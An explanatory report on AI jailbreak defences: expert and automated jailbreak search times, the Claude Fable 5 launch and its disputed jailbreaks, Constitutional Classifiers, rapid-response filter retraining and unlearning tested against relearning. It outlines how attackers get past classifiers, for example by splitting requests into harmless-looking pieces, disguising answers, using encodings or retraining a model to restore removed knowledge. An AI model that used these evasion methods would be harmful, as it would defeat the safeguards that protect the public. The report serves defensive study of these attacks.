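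| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other kinds of harm and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The second comparison helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to conflict. A company can truthfully report that experts struggled for hours to get biological information out of its new model, while users post abusive text they got from the same model in minutes. Companies have put their strongest safeguards around a few dangerous subjects. Those subjects also tend to have fewer harmless uses, so strict safeguards there inconvenience fewer people.

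These are only a few timings, and Davies called time a fairly rough measure. The testers had also developed more sophisticated attacks over the same two years. They might have needed more than seven hours on the second system with their older methods, so the timings may understate how much the safeguards improved.

The hours also measure only the search. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, using it again takes almost no time until the developer patches it. Suppose that a jailbreak works for an average of L hours before a patch stops it, and that the attacker then needs an average of E hours to find another. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

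L ÷ (L + E).

If a developer takes two weeks to patch each jailbreak, raising the time an expert needs to find a new one from 10 minutes to seven hours lowers the share of time the expert has a working jailbreak only from 99.95% to 98%. If patches take one hour, the same increase lowers that share from 86% to 12.5%. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore does little to keep out a determined expert unless the developer also patches them quickly.

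The calculation assumes that the attacker starts searching again immediately and that the company never closes the account. Many people who might misuse a model would give up long before seven hours or wouldn't know how to look for a new jailbreak. Having to find one could deter them even if patches are slow.

AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in the science scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted that more capable models tended to do a little better, but the difference was small next to the fortyfold rise in effort between the two systems in the first comparison. Both Davies and AISI's report attribute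 large gains like that mainly to the work companies put into safeguards.

Greater capability in a model can help an attacker, as it did when GPT-4 could decode requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. A weaker model monitoring the conversation may also be unable to decode such requests.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a fully automated method that found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems, a set of Anthropic's safety classifiers and OpenAI's classifier for prompts sent to GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one fully successful attack. The automated search cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's.

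Those prices are for finding one jailbreak with a method that already exists, so they leave out most of the effort. AISI's researchers needed months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The searches also used 660,000 and 800,000 queries, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to penalise. AISI acknowledges that so many blocked requests would probably have got a standard account banned.

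AISI told both companies about the method before publishing, and both added defences against it. AISI also withheld some details and all of the code. But it warns that the method is a general way of improving attacks, not a single attack that a company can patch. If a developer blocks one prompt the method has found, an attacker can run the search again.

Attackers may be able to repair a known jailbreak if a patch only makes it less reliable. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by government testers, that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

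### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after more testing for jailbreaks than most models receive. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that outsiders who were offered rewards for jailbreaks spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, and that specialist testing organisations then didn't find one either. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's total as thousands of hours, including work by the US government and AISI. If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 was, at least before launch, an exception to AISI's record of finding a universal jailbreak for every system.

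Much of this protection came from classifiers around the model. When a classifier flagged a request about a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The first public claim of a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak came within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have got past the safeguards with prompts alone, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that such claims and disputes now routinely follow new models from many companies.

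In a second finding, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

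Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

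These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have tried it on every kind of request it could work on. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result, since two of its main products were offline.

Anthropic patched the technique anyway by training a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security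 Guardrails* independently reported the return and the new classifier, but the 99% figure comes from Anthropic.

That figure covers the technique in Amazon's report, which makes it a better measure of the patch than a test of a single prompt, because one technique can produce many prompts. But Anthropic didn't publish a figure for related techniques an attacker might try next, or say how many attempts a new success would take. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Whether the attacker gained anything would depend on how vague the answers really were.

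The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic had already made Fable 5's classifiers stricter than those of any earlier model, so this added to an unusually high number of false alarms. Anthropic didn't report the size of the increase, so it's impossible to judge how much the patch inconvenienced users.

Anthropic said it would keep adjusting the classifier to reduce these false alarms. It has since done this with Fable 5's biology classifier, which now flags far fewer harmless questions than it did at launch. Changes like this make a model more useful, but a developer who loosens a classifier needs to test the old jailbreaks again. The 99% figure applies to the cybersecurity classifier as of the end of June.

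Fable 5 did well in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), an independent comparison of four models by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated attacks on the models, which it built by combining the basic components of known jailbreaks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

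Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories (Franco, 2026). The study used four families of jailbreak to make hundreds of thousands of attempts, and three other models checked every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

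The two results can both be right. FAR.AI was looking for a single prompt that works on most requests. An attacker who makes dozens of attempts at each request may succeed on many of them without ever finding such a prompt. Franco's categories also covered many more subjects than the highest-risk areas FAR.AI tested, and AISI's timings show how much weaker a model's safeguards can be outside those areas.

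FAR.AI warns against treating its result as proof of safety. It held back some attacks, and its main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some of the models, adding expert knowledge produced ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

Fable 5's safeguards lasted a few days at most if getting any forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak. But Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak as of 30 June, and FAR.AI had found none by the end of July.

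Anthropic's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could be either harmful or defensive, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The company therefore considers a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests in the safety margin. It classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

Anthropic expects a few mistakes within the margin and designed the classifiers to allow for them, so it has a reason to treat some failures as unimportant. But the company also decides where the margin ends, so outsiders may suspect it of calling a jailbreak minor for convenience. In June, the US government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic argues that the whole industry has this problem.

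With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
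- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the developer can't patch the jailbreak soon or if an attacker could combine it with another one. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

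A jailbreak can become less serious without any patch. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would provide no gain. A jailbreak may also become more serious without any change to the model if someone publishes a secret technique, because the technique is then easier to discover.

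This makes the scale useful for deciding which jailbreaks to patch first, but it doesn't measure how well a safeguard works. The technique in Amazon's examples got past a safeguard, yet by Anthropic's account the examples would probably have a capability gain of zero, because other models could produce the same results.

Scoring jailbreaks against what other models can do also means that if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model will score lower, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The lower score may be a fair measure of the extra risk from one jailbreak, even though the total danger to the public has gone up.

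Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most serious kind, such as one being used to cause devastating damage to power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it monitors outside submissions through a reporting programme for Fable 5. These measures are meant to shorten the time between a jailbreak's discovery and its patch, which is the L in the earlier calculation. The published draft sets no deadline for less serious jailbreaks.

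### Patches that protect only one company's models

When a developer retrains a model or adds a classifier to block a jailbreak, the jailbreak can still work on other companies' models. In January 2025 the security company KELA reported that a role-play jailbreak from about two years earlier, which OpenAI had since patched in its own models, still worked on R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. KELA sells security services, and its demonstration doesn't show how often the jailbreak worked, but one success is enough to show that R1 was still vulnerable.

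Jailbreaks spread between models more easily than defences do. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other companies. The most effective ones succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, a small open model. A user can try an old prompt on another model in a minute, but that model's developer has to learn about the weakness, build a defence and test it.

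The gap between developers was still large in 2026. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area it tested, would cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding one for cybersecurity alone would cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for less than $300. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks as well as Fable 5 did, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's tools, not the price of buying a jailbreak.

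FAR.AI says a person could find components of some of the successful attacks on public forums and code sites in about fifteen minutes. Every weakness it found involved a known kind of attack, and other developers were already using defences against each kind. So these kinds of attack kept working because some companies hadn't adopted defences that others had shown could work.

FAR.AI has proposed those existing defences as a minimum standard. It argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the least protected model that can do the dangerous task. By that reasoning, Anthropic's June patch would have protected people mainly against harm that only Fable 5 could help cause, because an attacker could switch to a less protected model for anything that model could do equally well.

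Developers can reduce the delay by sharing what they learn. AISI gave its automated method to both Anthropic and OpenAI before describing it publicly, which let each company prepare its own defence. The planned severity scale might also help by giving companies a common way to describe new jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. The developer of such a model can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded or force people to replace them. Users can also switch off any classifier that comes with the model and cheaply train its refusals away. AISI therefore considers jailbreaks of open-weight models impossible to patch. A prompt that works on a downloaded copy will keep working as long as someone keeps that copy unchanged.

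## Do filters and fast retraining hold better than a patch for one prompt?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can put a filter around it and replace the filter whenever a new jailbreak appears. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A small classifier used as a filter is cheap enough to retrain every week. Classifiers have held up better than patches for single prompts, largely because developers train them on many versions of each attack, but people who keep changing their attacks have still got past them.

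### How developers train a safety classifier

Anthropic begins with a written list of the kinds of content a classifier should allow or block. It calls this list a constitution, but the list is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a list about chemical weapons, which permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A list for fever syrup might permit reading a dose from the label but forbid giving a child's dose from memory.

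Anthropic then turns the list into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, without changing their meaning.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes further attacks.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors and fine-tunes a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

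The rewriting in step 2 gives the classifier far more wordings than people could write by hand, and Sharma's team found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped it catch more attacks. The classifier also needs examples from the permitted categories, because if every example about syrup were harmful, it could learn to block all mentions of syrup.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold, so users didn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer. During testing, a software fault let some people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so faults in the surrounding code can still let harmful text through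 when the classifier works.

To change what the system blocks, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains only the classifiers.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for real use.

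An improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model alone, a difference of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

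Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, reports that the company then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past the protections on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 95% block rate was measured on prompts written in advance, whereas these participants could see what failed and try something else.

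In further testing, some attackers got past the classifiers by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier to counter these attacks, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

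The team reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final system, a probe reads the main model's internal signals during every conversation, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those signals. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone.

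The next table compares four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Running costs are relative to the old design.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
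| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less, but it is less certain that it is more secure. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. If the system had been only as secure as the single exchange classifier, they would still have had an almost 50% chance of finding at most one. At the old design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they weren't, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes partway through the series.

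Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham's team rebuilt the old design for the comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as better-chosen thresholds.

No one in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the two exchange classifiers in sequence, or for the final system. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, with substantial effort and automated tools. AISI's automated search also beat a set of Anthropic's classifiers, so a prize programme can miss jailbreaks that exist.

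### The safety margin

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold widens the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to recognise four groups of requests:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that attackers and defenders both do, such as developing exploits
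- lower-risk work that mostly helps defenders, such as scanning public systems
- harmless work, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large part of the third, which makes up much of the safety margin.

The margin helps because many jailbreaks only make a request look somewhat safer. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that every clearly harmful request scores above 80, and that a jailbreak lowers any score by 20 points. With the threshold at 75, the jailbreak lets through requests that would have scored between 75 and 95, including many harmful ones. With the threshold at 50, it lets through only those that would have scored between 50 and 70, none of which is clearly harmful. A stronger jailbreak that lowered scores by more than 30 points could still let some clearly harmful requests through.

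Legitimate users pay for this protection. Let s be the share of requests that are harmful. If lowering the threshold blocks an extra share d of harmful requests and an extra share f of legitimate ones, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each additional harmful one is

((1 − s) ÷ s) × (f ÷ d).

Without retraining, Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector missed 4% of jailbreaks when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, and about 2% when it flagged 1%. Suppose a service with a filter like this receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

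| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

The lower threshold stops two more harmful requests a day but blocks about 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 4,500 for each extra harmful request stopped. If one request in 100 were harmful, that ratio would be only about 45 to one. A lower threshold is therefore easier to justify for subjects where harmful requests are common, or where a single successful one could be catastrophic.

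A false alarm on Fable 5 disrupts the user less because a weaker model still answers, but people still noticed. At launch, when Anthropic was blocking almost all biology, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a rewritten list that described harmless uses in more detail. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through, whereas retraining can reduce both errors if the classifier gets better at telling requests apart. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and risky research, but gave no figure. Outsiders therefore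 can't tell how much of the drop came from better classification and how much from a narrower safety margin.

### Retraining on variants of one jailbreak

A filter that nobody updates gets worse as attacks change. Piet's team trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When the researchers retrained it every week, using its own outputs to label the new prompts, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, at a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked because the jailbreaks people shared changed gradually. If the detector doesn't recognise a completely new kind of attack, it will give those prompts the wrong labels for retraining.

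Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a developer can learn from a single example. They showed a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to write similar prompts for other harmful requests, producing up to 1,000 variants. They then fine-tuned a filter on the variants and harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep overall refusals from rising.

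The experiment tested a filter against six kinds of jailbreak on three models. After the filter had learned from one example of each kind, success rates fell by 99.6% on average for new attacks in the same form, and by 93.6% for altered forms that the filter hadn't seen. In one case, the filter trained on attacks written in two simple codes, and the altered attacks used Morse code. All the altered attacks belonged to the same six kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would handle a new kind.

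When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time. Training it on 1,000 generated variants of each kind cut this to about 1.3%. The researchers also tried blocking fixed patterns of text, which worked well on attacks in the same form but much less well on altered ones. A patch for one prompt has the same weakness. The fine-tuned filter refused few additional harmless requests, but the researchers used the same collection of conversations for training and for this check, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

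*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used for a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a threat such as help with gambling, the harmless half includes requests on the same subject, such as asking for advice against gambling, so that the filter learns to classify requests by intent rather than topic.

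The system keeps every example that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It adds them to the data from earlier rounds and trains a new filter from the same base model. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that generated the training data were also weak in that language.

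Ming and colleagues tracked six of the threats through six updates. The scores below combine missed harm and false alarms into one number (F1), where 100 is perfect. The threats appear in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
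| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| False claims that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

None of the earlier fixes weakened by more than about half a point, even after five more updates. Retraining on all the saved data probably explains much of this, because each new filter was trained on the old threats again. But updates for earlier threats helped only a little with the next one, so Sangfor had to notice and fix each threat separately. The test prompts stayed the same throughout, and the record covers only a few months. It shows that later updates didn't undo the fixes, but not whether attackers could have found ways around them.

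### Noticing an attack nobody has seen

The 16 to 24 hours begin only after staff have spotted a threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is a filter meant to automate that step as well. It looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. Its performance on familiar prompts varied by only 0.4% as it updated. In Ming's comparison, though, it never reacted to the two kinds of false claims, because their ordinary language didn't look unusual.

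Piet and colleagues built a system that tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It removes the harmful question from the prompt, attaches the remaining text to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. The system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The regularly retrained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate, but the new system found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers think the system may be more useful for alerting staff than for retraining a filter automatically.

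Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for a new method of attack across a series of prompts. For each prompt and each known method k, they calculate pₖ, roughly the share of known examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt is. A small pₖ suggests that the prompt came from somewhere else. They then calculate

evidence = the smallest, over all k, of the average of −log pₖ for the last ten prompts.

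The evidence is high only if no single known method explains the recent prompts well. If the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the system sends the third prompt and all later ones in the series for stricter checks.

This detected a new method in 45.8% of test series, and a version that used the whole history of the series did so in 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing filter raised the share of originally successful attacks that were stopped by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the best case, that share rose from 39.7% to 49.7%, so about half of those attacks still got through. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

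Of every 100 additional prompts the system sent for checking, only about five to eight were attacks that would have succeeded. The test series also consisted entirely of attack prompts, so the results don't show how often the system would flag an ordinary user by mistake.

### Buying time

Defences tested only against fixed attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A reported block rate therefore measures how well a defence stops the attacks in the test, and is little guide to what a determined person could do next. That applies to the 95% for Anthropic's improved classifiers, the 99.6% for rapid response and Sangfor's scores. The prize programmes are better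 evidence because participants could change their approach, but they show only what those people found in the time they had.

Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make jailbreaks hard to find and to have other defences in place when one works. Someone searching for a jailbreak will usually set off the classifiers many times, which gives staff a chance to investigate the account and update the classifiers. During its public challenge in 2025, Anthropic did not investigate accounts or update the classifiers, and participants got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader. A real attacker would have to judge the answers without that feedback, perhaps by trying to follow the instructions.

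If retraining the filter took 16 hours and an expert needed seven hours to find each new jailbreak, the expert would have a working one 70% of the time, by the earlier formula, L ÷ (L + E). If the search took 30 hours, as it did for the one high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's final system, the share would fall to 35%. Both figures would be higher if the developer took days to notice each jailbreak.

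An imperfect filter can also protect better against a long project than against a single question. In the prototype test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. From this result, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. If someone needed detailed answers for ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the steps wouldn't be independent for someone who had one, since the same method would work on nearly all of them.

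Peng and colleagues note that rapid response works best when each failure does limited harm and an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. The developer then has time to notice the jailbreak and retrain the filter. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, the developer has to block it the first time.

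## Can the capability itself be taken out?

Refusal training and filters leave the skill in the model, so they have to work every time. If a developer could remove the skill, a jailbreak or later fine-tuning would have nothing to bring back. The two main ways to try this are unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose something it knows, and data filtering, which keeps the material out of pretraining so the model never learns it.

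Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from answering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data, and one of the resulting models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A useless answer is a good result if someone wants help with a weapon, but a parent who asks about fever syrup and gets an invented dose is worse off than one who gets a refusal.

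### What unlearning optimises

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text. One simple unlearning method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the text to forget while keeping it low on other text. The algorithm minimises

−(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep),

where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers often use as a comparison, changes the model's internal states instead. For text on the unwanted subject, it minimises

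‖h − c·u‖²,

where h is the internal state, u is a random direction and c is a fixed number. This pushes the state towards noise that later layers can't use. A second term keeps the states for other text close to what they were.

Researchers usually judge whether unlearning worked with multiple-choice questions. Many use WMDP, a public test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in biological or computer attacks. Ideally, the unlearned model scores about 25% on these four-option questions, the same as guessing, and does as well as before on everything else. But a model could also score 25% if it still had the knowledge and had only stopped using it, as happens with refusal training.

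### The relearning test

Retraining the model on the forgotten facts can't settle which of these has happened, because the model might simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by retraining on some facts and testing others:

1. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of different events in the twentieth century, and split them into five parts.
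2. They made the model unlearn all five.
3. They fine-tuned it on four of the parts, 628 questions in all.
4. They tested it on the 157 questions in the fifth.

Learning when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event, so if the model can suddenly answer questions in the fifth part, the answers must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They measured

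recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Guessing alone would give a much lower rate, about 39% if the original model scored 64%. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

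The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35% with two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Tests that use invented facts may therefore overstate how well an unlearning method works on knowledge from pretraining.

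Passing the test doesn't prove that the capability was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. A model can also pass because unlearning has broken it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B most damaged by unlearning regained at most 1.2 percentage points after retraining and remained broken. In the same study, RMU had lowered the score of another model, Zephyr, to near chance, but retraining raised it by 28 points.

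### Why facts return, and better methods

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) found that unlearning often damages something more general than the targeted fact. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by losing that fact, for example, or by losing its grasp of what "capital" means. In a small model, unlearning this fact also unlearned the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on other capitals repairs the general damage, which also restores the fact about Paris.

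Their method, CIR, finds the patterns in a model's internal signals that are common to many texts and removes them before calculating each change to the weights. The remaining signals are mostly specific to the fact being unlearned. The researchers stop once the model's error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%, because in their experiments unlearning beyond that point was usually reversible.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a mathematical account of the same weakness. Internal states vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along a direction that retraining reverses is about

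1 − exp(−c σ² t),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c σ² t is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, so its effects are the easiest to undo.

Xiao and colleagues added a step to CIR that steers unlearning towards the low-variance directions. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B.

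| Subject and method | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology, combined method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Computer attacks, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Computer attacks, combined method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Dates of events, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Dates of events, combined method | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

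With the combined method, accuracy on biology stayed close to chance even after retraining. The model scored 63.8–64.7% on a broad exam, down from 65.1%, while RMU cut the score to 45.5–56.8%. The combined method also reduced recovery in two other models of similar size.

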